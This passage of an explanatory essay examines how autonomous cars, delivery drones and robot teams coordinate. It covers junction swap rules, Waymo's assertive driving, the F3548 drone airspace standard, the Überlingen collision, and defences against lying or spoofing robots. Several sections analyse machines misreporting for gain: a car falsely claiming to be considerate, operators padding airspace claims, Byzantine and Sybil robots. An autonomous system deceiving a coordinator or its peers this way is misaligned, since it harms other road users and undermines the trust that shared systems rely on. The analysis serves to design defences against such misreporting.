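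The test measures how well a computer predicts the behavior of human drivers in recordings, so it does not show any gain in public welfare, such as faster or safer journeys. Better prediction also need not lead to more considerate driving. A car could use the same estimate to decide when it can safely turn or to identify drivers who will back down if it cuts in front of them.

A driver's angle is also less stable than the word "orientation" suggests. In one recorded merge, a driver left no room and seemed egoistic, dropped back a few seconds later and seemed more prosocial, then closed the gap and seemed egoistic again. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the others, which may have more to do with their lane ending than with their character. Because the method fits an angle to movements, it could classify a driver who falls back while looking at a phone as prosocial.

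### Trading places at a junction

A computer that communicates with all the cars can arrange trades between them, which a considerate driver helping one car at a time cannot do. *Sharing is Caring*, a 2019 robotics conference paper by Buckman, Pierson, Rus and colleagues, simulates a junction with a central coordinator. Each approaching car requests a slot, and the coordinator first puts the cars in order of arrival. It reserves only the patches of road that each car will use, so cars whose paths don't cross can go at the same time. It then works down the queue, checking whether each pair of neighbours should swap places.

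Suppose car A is just ahead of car B, and a swap would make A wait a seconds longer and B wait b seconds less. The coordinator makes the swap only if it improves both cars' scores, by their own weights:

For A: b · sin(φA) > a · cos(φA)

For B: b · cos(φB) > a · sin(φB)

The model allows angles from 0° to 45°. Within that range, B always agrees if it saves more time than A loses, so the outcome depends on A. At 45°, A gives up its place whenever B saves more than A loses. At 30°, B has to save at least 1.7 times as much as A loses. At 0°, A gives up its place only if that shortens its own wait. If A loses 2 seconds and B saves 6, as in the left turn, A again needs an angle above 18°.

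The researchers ran 25 simulations of 12 cars each under four conditions. In the mixed group, each car was equally likely to have an angle of 0°, 30° or 45°.

| Condition | Average wait | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival, no swaps | 5.25 s | |
| Swaps, all cars egoistic | 4.94 s | 6% |
| Swaps, mixed angles | 4.43 s | 16% |
| Swaps, all cars prosocial | 4.07 s | 22% |

Unlike the highway test, this one measured a benefit to the group, though only in a small simulation. Waits also became more even. Egoistic cars gained more than prosocial ones, but Buckman and colleagues found that the prosocial cars were not much worse off.

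The average wait was longer when there were more human drivers, because they don't tell the coordinator which way they will turn, so it has to reserve every path they might take. Swaps still worked better than strict order of arrival, but some of the benefit came from making human drivers wait longer. When all the cars were prosocial, swaps tended to move driverless cars ahead of human drivers, because a driverless car needs less of the junction.

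In the model, each car accepts the rule every time it swaps, unlike the robots in a warehouse. Human drivers would only partly be accepting it, because the model assumes that the system can observe how considerate they are, and a person could lose their place because software had judged them to be generous. The coordinator also considers only the two cars in a swap, although the cars stuck behind A also have to wait. Traffic signals would enforce the result.

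### What a car could gain by lying

The simulations give every car a known angle, so lying doesn't arise. The swap rule shows that if it did, the outcome would depend on what the car's principal wants.

Suppose the principal really does care about other drivers, and the car's true angle is 45°. In a single swap, lying about the angle can only hurt the principal. If the car reports 0° in the example above, it keeps its place and misses a swap that the principal would have preferred. If its true angle is 10° and it reports 45°, it has to make a swap that the principal would rather have refused. The coordinator makes a swap only when the car's score, calculated from its reported angle, goes up, so an honest report vetoes exactly the swaps that the principal would refuse. This guarantee doesn't extend to a whole queue, because one swap affects which swaps come next.

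If the principal cares only about the car's own waiting time but has promised everyone a considerate car, the best angle to report in any single swap is 0°. A car at the front that reports 0° never gives up time, and a car behind that reports it still accepts every swap that saves it time. In the example, reporting 0° instead of 45° saves the lying car 2 seconds and makes its neighbour wait 6 seconds longer.

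If every company did this, the average wait would be 4.94 seconds instead of 4.07. The companies would be better off on average if they all reported 45°, but each gains by reporting 0°, so the weights meant to solve the social dilemma create another. The coordinator couldn't detect the lie from one refusal, because an honest egoist would have refused too. Somebody would have to inspect the software, or record enough refusals to show that a supposedly considerate fleet never gives way.

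### A rule that every company would want the others to follow

Another approach is to settle how machines should behave before they meet. Loke (2021), in *Designed to Cooperate*, argues that robots and cars with different owners should cooperate by default when they share public space, and consider alternatives only if problems arise. Loke, a computer scientist at Deakin University in Australia, takes the idea from Immanuel Kant's test for a moral rule, which is whether you could want everybody to follow it. Each machine would choose the action that would work best if all of them took it, instead of its own best reply to whatever the others are doing.

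This solves the second pavement game, because each robot would want all of them to give way. In the first game, the robots would still need a convention about which side to keep to.

The rule may also give different answers to different companies. Take the left turn again, and suppose a company's cars are the ones turning in a share s of these meetings and the ones with priority in the rest. If every car yields, the company's average gain per meeting, in seconds, is

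6s − 2(1 − s) = 8s − 2

This is positive only if s is above 1/4. A taxi company whose cars turn as often as anyone else's would want everyone to yield, but a haulage company whose lorries mostly drive straight along main roads might not. Loke acknowledges that each party may assign different payoffs and so reach a different answer.

Loke's main example is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Suppose half a stag is worth 4, a rabbit 2, and a failed attempt at the stag 0. Loke calls cooperation clearly the best strategy, but with these values it is better only if the chance that the other hunter will help is above one half. If each expects the other to hunt rabbits, neither gains by switching to the stag. Loke concedes that a machine built to cooperate might lose out, or that others might take advantage of it.

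Loke suggests certification, in which a robot would have to pass a test of cooperative behaviour before using the streets, much as people take a driving test. No test could cover every situation, however. A city, which has authority over its streets, could also write the rules for cooperating and run a platform from which robots download them. These measures would address the problem of lying better than relying on each company to report its own angle.

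### Later simulations with more considerate cars

Later simulations gave mixed results on how much consideration for other drivers helps. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Toghi, Valiente and colleagues trained driverless cars by trial and error over 15,000 simulated highway merges and tested them on 2,000 new ones. In the main test, a human-driven car had to join from a ramp, and a driverless car usually had to make room for it.

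The merge failed 74.4% of the time with a single considerate driverless car and 12.2% of the time when the driverless cars formed a considerate group. When the researchers varied the angle, they found the fewest crashes and failed merges somewhere between complete selfishness and complete altruism.

They also separated the weight driverless cars gave to each other from the weight they gave to people. When the cars were considerate only to other driverless cars, the human driver failed to merge in most runs, so cooperation among machines can still leave people stuck on the ramp. Even the successful version raises a question of consent. Toghi and colleagues describe two driverless cars slowing down one human driver so that another can reach an exit, and the first driver has no say.

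The success rates depend on the design of the simulator. Its human drivers follow a fairly conservative formula, and a car that fails to merge can't stop, so it hits a barrier at the end of the ramp.

Ordinary highway driving showed much less benefit. In *Semi-Cooperative Planning in Mixed Human-Autonomous Environments*, a doctoral thesis that Rus supervised, Buckman (2023) simulated 24 cars with different preferred speeds and varied the share that were prosocial from none to all. Each car planned its own path without a coordinator. Average speed did not improve significantly as the share of prosocial cars rose, and it fell slightly when all the cars were prosocial. Buckman suggests that too few egoistic cars may have been left to benefit from the others' cooperation.

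The junction had a coordinator that could find a worthwhile trade between two cars and make sure both carried it out. On the highway, a lane change that helped one car could hurt another. Buckman concludes that driverless cars need more explicit coordination.

### Drivers who take advantage

The highway simulations also support the main objection to considerate cars, that selfish drivers will exploit them. Egoistic cars went faster as more of the other cars became prosocial, while the prosocial cars' speeds hardly changed.

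The second pavement game shows why a considerate robot has trouble defending itself against a selfish one. Suppose a considerate robot (at 45°) meets an egoist (at 0°). The egoist pushes on and scores 5, while the considerate robot gives way and scores 0. If the considerate robot pushed on too, each would score 1. It can't credibly threaten to do so, because it cares about the sum of the scores, which is 5 if it gives way and 2 if it doesn't. Concern for others removed the dilemma between two considerate robots, but it also removes the threat of retaliation that could have deterred a selfish one.

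This is worse on real roads because a human driver can see that the car ahead is a robotaxi and learn over time that this make of car always gives way. The robotaxi has to start from scratch with each new driver.

One reply is that the car in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* estimates each driver's angle and won't turn in front of someone who seems unlikely to slow down. This protects it from a crash, but the selfish driver still goes first. To resist exploitation, the car would also have to change its own angle, and be considerate only to drivers who are considerate in return. That would work somewhat like tit for tat, but retaliating with a two-tonne vehicle could be dangerous. It would also require a reliable estimate of the other driver's angle, which the car often gets only when the two are already close together.

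Another reply is that exploitation does little harm to considerate cars, which lost little or nothing on average in both the junction and the highway simulations. This is a good answer for the public, which benefits if one car's small delay saves another a long one, but it is a weaker answer for a company deciding how to program its cars, since most of the benefit goes to other people's cars.

Sometimes we want a vehicle, such as an ambulance, to take advantage of others. Buckman also simulated one that gave no weight to the cars around it. In 38 seconds of dense traffic, it covered an average of 473 metres among egoistic drivers and 506 metres among drivers at 45°. In separate runs with light traffic, the drivers' angles made no difference.

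The objection is therefore strong against a car that gives way to everyone and weaker against one that adjusts to the driver it meets. It is hard to tell from these studies how strong the objection is in practice, because none of the simulated drivers could spend weeks learning which cars always let them in.

### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

The companies that run driverless cars have meanwhile moved towards more assertive driving. Fortune (2015) reported that Google was designing its cars to drive more like people. In June 2025, SFist (2025) described a similar change at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo cars in San Francisco were starting to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Most human drivers do the same, though it is technically against the rules.

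Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to Human Progress' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, an extract from a newspaper report. He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. One passenger spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. The full report, published under the same title in The Wall Street Journal (2025), says that Waymo's cars will now go round a stopped delivery truck even if they have to cross a double line.

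Driving like this is not necessarily selfish, because a car that stops may hold up many more drivers than the two in the left-turn formula. If yielding delays the oncoming car and three cars behind it by 2 seconds each, they lose 8 seconds in total to save the turning car 6. A driver who weighs everyone's time equally should keep going. Ludwick makes this kind of argument. But Waymo also earns more if its cars finish their trips sooner, so its interests happen to coincide with those of the drivers behind, while the pedestrian at the crosswalk gains nothing from the rolling start.

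Copying human drivers also means copying their bad habits. Schwarting and colleagues wanted a driverless car to behave as people expect, and learned its rewards from human driving. A rolling start at a crosswalk is predictable to people who expect it, but it still breaks the rules. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* mentions that police stopped a driverless car after it made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, California. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, called the more aggressive driving a bizarre move for a company with such a good safety record.

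Waymo decides how assertive its cars are, and other road users have to live with the result. The number of people affected is growing quickly. By early 2026 Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities with about 3,000 cars, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By August it was operating in 15, and its cars kept encountering situations they had not been prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The Los Angeles Times column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes Santa Monica residents complaining about cars that beep around the clock at charging stations. The city demanded that the lots close for part of the day, and Waymo and the city are now suing each other.

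Waymo reports that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers across 100 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence that the cars have been safe overall, although the figure is the company's own. It is little help in judging their newer, more assertive style, because it combines miles from before and after the change. US federal agencies are investigating how the cars behave around school buses, where the law requires drivers to stop and wait no matter how many cars are behind them.

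## Delivery drones of rival companies in one airspace

Competing drone delivery companies around Dallas, Texas, have agreed on a rule about who gives way, whereas Waymo decides by itself how assertive its cars should be. The drone companies' software applies the rule to thousands of flights a month. Before a drone takes off, its operator reserves the airspace it will use. If a competitor has already reserved part of that airspace for the same time, the drone has to take another route or leave at another time.

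Delivery drones fly beyond their pilots' sight, at low altitudes where air traffic controllers don't direct traffic. Operators used to warn one another by filing notices for pilots to read. That method does not suit frequent, closely spaced automated flights, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's overview *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*.

### How a drone reserves its airspace

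The companies follow ASTM International's 2021 technical standard, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548). Under F3548, a flight plan is a chain of overlapping blocks of airspace, each with a start time and an end time. The blocks are larger than the drone's path, to allow for wind, navigation errors and a late departure.

An operator can run its own planning system or hire a supplier to run one. The procedure is the same either way:

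1. The system draws the blocks that the flight needs.
2. It checks a shared directory, which holds the rough location of every plan and the contact details of the system that manages it. The full plans stay with the companies.
3. It requests the full plans of nearby flights and compares the blocks. Two plans conflict if a block from one and a block from the other share at least one point in space and overlap in time.
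4. If there is a conflict, the flight with the lower priority has to change. Where two flights have the same priority and the regulator does not allow them to overlap, the one that planned first keeps its blocks.
5. Once the plan has no forbidden conflicts, the system files it. The operator activates it at take-off and ends it when the drone has finished.

The directory also tracks the version of each plan, so that no company relies on an out-of-date one. F3548 is designed to let each company work out for itself how to avoid a conflict. If the company can't find a way, the flight does not go ahead.

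This is like the last version of the pavement game, in which a collision would damage both robots, except that the order of filing determines who gives way. Once company A's plan is in the system, company B has no reason to fly through it, because a crash would destroy B's drone too. The companies are tempted to cheat earlier, when they decide how soon to file and how much airspace to claim.

### Two flights that overlap by one minute

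Suppose two companies' drones both have to cross the same road junction on an ordinary delivery.

| | Time of filing | Block over the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 11:40 | 12:03 to 12:07 |
| Drone B, first plan | 11:55 | 12:06 to 12:10 |

The blocks overlap from 12:06 to 12:07. B filed later, so B has to move, and its operator has three obvious choices:

| Change to B's plan | Cost to B |
|---|---|
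| Take off later | just over 1 minute |
| Fly round the block, adding 750 metres at 25 metres a second | 30 seconds and some battery |
| Fly over the block | some battery, if there is free airspace above |

A's plan does not change. A may need only ten seconds of its four minutes to cross the junction, so the drones might never have come close to each other. B still has to give way for the full four minutes, most of which may be A's margin for error.

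The rule also doesn't depend on which drone could move most cheaply. Suppose a minute's delay costs A's operator 10 cents, because its drone is carrying batteries, and costs B's operator a dollar, because its drone is carrying a hot meal. If B can only wait, the delay costs a dollar instead of 10 cents. The coordinator in the junction simulations looked for such swaps, but F3548 has no procedure for them. If the regulator gave B's flight a higher priority, for instance because it was carrying a defibrillator, A would have to plan around B even though A had filed first.

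### Who wrote the rule

An ASTM subcommittee on flight operations drafted F3548 with a diverse group of industry contributors, according to ASTM's *New Standard Will Help Satisfy Traffic Management Requirements for Drones*. One of them was Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, which described itself as an active contributor to drone standards while the work was under way (Wing, 2020). Some of the companies that have to give way under the system therefore also help draft and run it.

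In the United States, any operator with permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight can choose to join what the FAA calls an operational evaluation, run by a consortium of operators and service suppliers. The FAA issues a letter of acceptance to a supplier that has signed the consortium's governance agreement and passed automated tests of its software. Autonomy Global's *Approving UTM Services* gives 60 days as an example of the time allowed for the tests. The first four letters went to ANRA Technologies, DroneUp, Wing and Zipline, according to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*.

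Operators have a practical reason to join. They need a waiver or exemption to fly beyond the pilot's sight, and when they apply, the FAA can give them credit for using an accepted service.

The European Union has made a similar rule compulsory in some places. Its U-space regulation, Implementing Regulation 2021/664, has applied since January 2023 and lets each member state decide where to set up U-space airspace. Operators in that airspace must obtain authorisation for each flight through a certified service provider. Providers give priority to police, medical, rescue and similar flights, and handle requests of equal priority in order of arrival. European guidance names F3548 as one possible way to comply, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*.

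The American agreement between suppliers has also influenced practice abroad. A task force led by the Swiss aviation office drew on experience in North Texas to write a template for such agreements, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GUTMA releases USS data sharing and governance agreement template*.

### What happens to an operator that breaks it

F3548 works mainly by refusing permission and warning other operators. Where the regulator forbids overlapping flight plans, an operator can't activate a plan that conflicts with another. If a drone leaves its planned blocks of airspace, the system marks it as nonconforming, adds blocks covering where it may go, and alerts nearby operators. A drone that doesn't return to its plan within a set time can no longer resume it.

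In the short run, a drone that strays from its plan gets more airspace. Other operators have to plan around the extra blocks of airspace, and if these cover a flight already under way, that flight's operator must decide how to respond. This is sensible for safety, because a drone that has lost control can't obey a rule, but it burdens operators that kept to their plans.

The system therefore also tracks how often each operator's drones stay inside their blocks over time. An operator that does badly receives a notification. ASTM treats repeated failures as a sign of badly drawn plans or poor procedures that need correcting. Heavier penalties are up to regulators. In the United States, the FAA has far more power over a delivery company than a notification does, because it decides who may fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

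### Shared flights around Dallas

The FAA (2024) announced on 30 July 2024 that it had authorised Zipline and Wing to deliver in the same Dallas airspace, the first time it had done this for several commercial drone operators. Flytrex and Wing announced on 28 May 2025 that they were using a strategic flight coordination system in daily operations near Dallas (*Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace*, Business Wire).

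The most detailed figures come from Flytrex and cover January and February 2026. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports that Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 flights in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie, on the edges of the Dallas area. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Flytrex reports no airspace conflicts.

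This shows that competitors can run the procedure every day in heavy traffic, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. F3548 defines a conflict as an overlap between two plans, and the software exists to stop operators from activating such plans, so a working system should produce zero conflicts almost by definition. The figure does not count near misses. Judging safety would require knowing how often drones left their blocks and how close they came to one another. Data on how many plans overlapped at first, which company had to move, and how long its customers waited would help show whether the procedure is fair.

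Even if Flytrex's figure means that no drones came dangerously close, 8,000 flights are too few to rule out a rare danger. If each flight carries the same independent risk, 8,000 flights without a dangerous approach are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as about 1 in 2,700 per flight.

Flytrex says the national programme included 17 suppliers and operators by January 2026. Shai Karassikov, Flytrex's product manager and co-chair of the programme's technical committee, called the Dallas results "a proof of concept for the entire industry."

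### The US rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

American operators still depend on waivers and exemptions because the FAA has not finished its general rule for these flights, known as Part 108. The FAA proposed the rule on 7 August 2025. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House, has had the final version since 10 July 2026, and the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

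An executive order had set an earlier target of 1 February. A government shutdown delayed the work, and in January the FAA reopened public comment on how aircraft should make their positions known and which should give way. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final rule would be very close to what the public had already seen. He also said the transportation secretary did not want to protect established companies from newcomers.

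The proposal would replace individual waivers with permits for lower-risk operations and certificates for others. According to an FAA fact sheet, some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load. The proposal would also create a legal category for companies that compare flight plans and monitor drones. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that an operator could hire such a company or do this work itself.

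The amount of evidence for a rule of this size is disputed. In June 2025, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had not yet approved operations on a large enough scale. Wing's Reinaldo Negron disagreed, pointing out in Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM* that the proposal cites an independent check of ASTM's safety case by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

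Private pilots have the most reason to object to the proposal. At present, every drone operator needs a way to avoid crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This would shift some of the duty to avoid collisions to pilots who took no part in the drone companies' agreement and who may find a small drone hard to see.

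### How companies could exploit the order of filing

A rule that gives priority to whoever files first favours companies that can plan their flights early. A company that restocks pharmacies can file its flights the day before, but one that delivers hot food learns of an order only a few minutes before take-off. When their routes cross, the food company will nearly always have to change its flight. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) makes this objection, but also gives the argument for the rule, that every operator has the same chance to be first.

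Companies can also claim more airspace than they need. Suppose A reserves the junction for a minutes and B needs it for b minutes. B's plan conflicts with A's if B's block starts during A's block or less than b minutes before it. That rules out a + b minutes of possible starting times.

| A's block | B's block | Starting times closed to B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
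| 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |

If A doubles its block, it can leave late without breaking its plan, but it closes 50% more starting times to B. B has the same reason to enlarge its blocks on the flights it files first. If both companies double their blocks, each closes twice as many starting times to the other, and both may end up worse off than if they had reserved only what they needed. This is a social dilemma like the one in the second pavement game, although no drone breaks its flight plan.

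Under F3548, operators are supposed to keep their blocks as small as safety allows, but its monitoring may encourage larger ones. It measures how reliably drones stay inside their blocks, and staying inside is easier when the blocks are large. A company could also reserve several departure times for one parcel and delete the ones it did not use.

ASTM states that F3548 sets no requirements for fairness. The standard does require companies to log information that could help in writing such requirements later. In its 2020 interview about the draft, Wing said that basic functions would come first and negotiation over airspace later. ASTM now lists negotiation, priority and fairness as topics for the planned revision. The FAA says the consortium's framework "assures equitable access to shared airspace". Until F3548 has fairness requirements, that assurance has to rest on the governance agreement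 between the companies.

### Auctions, quotas and three measures of fairness

An auction would give a contested time to the company that would lose more by waiting. In the junction example, A would pay up to 10 cents to keep its minute and B up to a dollar. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, B keeps its time for 10 cents and A waits. The delay then costs 10 cents instead of a dollar. Padding would also become expensive, because a company would pay for every extra minute it reserved.

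Some people consider auctions fair because only the bids count. Others object that operators have very different amounts of money, as *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* notes. A large company could outbid a local one for the busiest routes at dinner time, even if the local company's customers needed their deliveries more.

A quota would instead limit how many flights each company could file early. Its effect would depend on how the regulator divided the early places. Suppose there are 100 early places an hour, and one company flies 90 times an hour and another 10 times. Equal quotas of 50 would leave the large company 40 places short and the small one with 40 it could not use. Quotas based on past traffic would fit current demand better, but would make it harder for the small company to grow.

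Choosing between such schemes requires a measure of welfare, and reasonable measures rank them differently. *FairFly* (2020), which proposes a way to plan routes for drones with different operators, gives the example of two missions that must both finish within 10 minutes. It would seem unfair to give one drone a 1-minute path and the other a 9-minute path if a more balanced plan existed. Suppose there are three possible plans, and a drone's benefit is the number of minutes left before its deadline when it finishes.

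| Plan | Flight times | Minutes to spare | Total to spare | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 9 | 9 and 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 and 7 | 6 and 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 and 6.5 | 4 and 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

Plan 1 has the largest total. Plan 3 is best by the egalitarian measure, which ranks plans only by the result for the worst-off drone. Plan 2 is best by proportional fairness, under which a plan is fair if switching to any other plan would bring percentage gains that add up to no more than the percentage losses. Switching from plan 2 to plan 1 gives the first drone 50% more time to spare but the second 67% less. Switching to plan 3 instead gives the first drone 33% less and the second only 17% more.

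*FairFly* defines three notions of fairness, one of which gives priority to privileged operators. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* concludes that the regulator must ultimately choose. Even an algorithm that finds the plan scoring highest on a given measure can't determine which measure the public should want.

### Airliners and the Überlingen collision

Airliners have a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that acts in the last seconds before a possible crash. When the units on two aircraft detect a dangerous approach, they exchange radio messages and give complementary commands, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both units choose the same direction, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice. This arbitrary rule works because the crews don't care who goes up as long as the other goes down, so nobody gains by filing a flight plan early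 or claiming to be in a hurry.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two were both flying at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900 feet, and everyone on board died.

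| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends, as TCAS commanded |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered | Tupolev passes below | collision |
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS commanded | Tupolev passes above | Tupolev passes well above |

The controller's order alone could have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the crash, so it would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. TCAS would also have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, which put the Boeing in the Tupolev's path. Having only some crews comply with a system like TCAS can therefore be more dangerous than having none comply.

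German accident investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, later stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its commands when one aircraft isn't complying.

Drone operators face a similar problem when a drone can't dodge something in flight without leaving its reserved blocks. F3548 does not cover the manoeuvre. If the operator can't find a new plan free of conflicts, the drone may have to abandon its current one, and the system warns nearby operators where the drone may go. The system does not coordinate their responses the way TCAS does for two crews.

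The software can't check a drone's flight plan against one that nobody filed. ASTM estimates that comparing plans makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending largely on how many operators take part and how often drones leave their plans. Suppose the reduction is 1,000-fold when both drones take part and zero otherwise, and that drones meet at random. If 90% of drones took part, collisions would then be only about five times less likely overall, because 19% of encounters would involve at least one drone outside the system.

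| Share of drones taking part | Share of meetings in which both take part | Overall reduction in collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | about 5-fold |
| 99% | 98% | about 48-fold |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | about 330-fold |

If one drone in ten stays out of the shared system, most of the benefit is lost, even for companies that follow every step. Voluntary membership can work in the Dallas area while a few delivery companies make most of the flights, but it becomes harder to justify as more operators arrive, because each one that stays out puts other companies' drones at risk as well as its own.

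## Robot teams in which some members lie

The drone companies around Dallas largely have to trust one another not to claim more airspace than they need. A team of robots with no central controller depends even more on trust, because each robot senses only its own surroundings and learns the rest from the others' messages. Engineers call a robot that sends its team false information a Byzantine robot, whether the cause is a loose wire or an attacker. The name comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them may be traitors.

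Each robot in such a team is supposed to report what it measured and combine the reports in the same way as the others. Nobody is in charge of enforcing this rule, so the honest robots have to protect it by how they treat the messages they receive.

### Agreement by repeated averaging

Suppose four robots in a lake measure the water temperature as 10, 11, 12 and 11 degrees and need to agree on one figure. Each robot sends its figure to the robots in range, replaces it with the average of that figure and the ones it receives, and repeats. Engineers call this consensus by averaging. If all four robots hear one another, they agree on 11 after one round. If each hears only its nearest neighbours, agreement takes longer, but the figures still get closer to one another as long as messages can travel from any robot to any other.

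If a fifth robot joins and reports 100, the average of the five figures is 28.8, far above anything an honest robot measured. The error grows if the fifth robot ignores the others and keeps sending 100.

| Round | Figure held by each honest robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 |
| 3 | 54.4 |
| 10 | 90.4 |
| 20 | 99.0 |

In each round, the four honest robots' estimates move a fifth of the remaining distance to 100, so they end up agreeing with the false report. A robot with a stuck thermometer would do as much damage as one that lied deliberately.

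### Discarding the extremes

The simplest defence is to drop the highest and lowest readings before averaging. That leaves 11, 12 and 11, with an average of about 11.3. The robots don't need to work out which of them is lying, but they also discard an honest reading of 10.

The general version of this method is called the weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. The designer first chooses F, the maximum number of lying neighbours that any robot should have to cope with. In each round, a robot discards the F highest figures above its own and the F lowest figures below its own. If there are fewer than F on one side, it discards all of those. It then averages the rest with its own figure. With F set to 1, the robot at 10 discards only the 100 and moves to 11. The other three discard both the 100 and the 10, and move to about 11.3.

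If the network has enough connections, the honest robots will agree on a figure between their lowest and highest starting figures, according to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017). That figure may differ from the average of their starting figures. Here the average is 11, but the robots settle nearer 11.3.

F limits the number of liars near each robot, so a large team can contain more than F in total if they are spread out. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) proves that the method works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group has a member that hears from at least 2F + 1 robots outside the group. Up to F of those outsiders may be liars, and the robot may discard the figures from F honest ones as too extreme. That still leaves at least one honest figure from outside,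 which keeps the group from settling on a separate figure of its own.

If five robots all hear one another, at least one of any two non-overlapping groups of them has at most two members, and each member of that group hears at least three robots outside it. The team can therefore tolerate one liar. It would need nine robots that all hear one another to have the same guarantee against two liars.

Having many connections is not enough if they are in the wrong places. Suppose each robot in two clusters of ten hears everyone in its own cluster and one robot in the other. One cluster has measured 10 and the other 20. With F set to 1, every robot discards the only figure it receives from the other cluster, so the two never agree, even though nobody is lying. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes this kind of stalemate. It also cites a limit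 on every method, which is that F liars working together can block agreement on some quantities if removing 2F robots or fewer would split the network. Connections also change as robots move, so *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) works on controlling the robots so that the network keeps the connections it needs.

### One robot with several names

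Trimming has a serious weakness because it treats each name as a separate robot. Suppose the fifth robot in the lake reports 100 under three different names. The team now has seven figures, and dropping the highest and lowest leaves 11, 11, 12, 100 and 100, which average 46.8.

The designer could raise F to 3. Dropping three figures at each end would then leave only the 12, which a robot did measure. But if the liar invents a fourth name, 12 and 100 remain, and their average is 56. The liar can invent names freely, while each extra honest figure requires another robot.

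Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The usual defence is for a trusted authority to issue each robot a cryptographic key, but that is awkward for teams whose members come and go.

### Checking where a signal comes from

In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, Gil, Kumar, Daniela Rus and colleagues (2015) detected false identities by relying on the fact that a robot can invent a name much more easily than it can transmit from two places at once. In their experiments, small helicopters served ground robots, which reported their positions by Wi-Fi. An attacker could pretend to be several ground robots and draw the helicopters away from the real ones. The researchers assumed that the helicopters were honest.

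The check has three steps:

1. The helicopter spins on the spot and measures the signal with two antennas. Software combines the measurements to show how much power arrives from each direction. A typical result has one peak for the direct path and others for reflections off walls.
2. The software calculates how likely it is that the customer is in the direction it claims. It also compares the customer's pattern of peaks with everyone else's.
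3. It multiplies these results into a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is low if the customer's claimed position is wrong or if its pattern matches another customer's.

If β is the likelihood that the reported direction is true, and γ1, γ2 and so on measure the similarity to each other customer, the score is

α = β · (1 − γ1) · (1 − γ2) · …

A real customer with a β of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.02 to each of two others would score about 0.91. An invented customer with a β of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.9 to its twin would score about 0.04. The researchers rejected any customer who scored below 0.5.

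An attacker might try to disguise its names by transmitting each at a different power. This fools a check based on signal strength, but Gil and colleagues use the ratio between the signals at the two antennas, which stays the same because a change in power affects both signals equally.

| Attacker | False identities caught, by direction | Real customers rejected, by direction | False identities caught, by signal strength | Real customers rejected, by signal strength |
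|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
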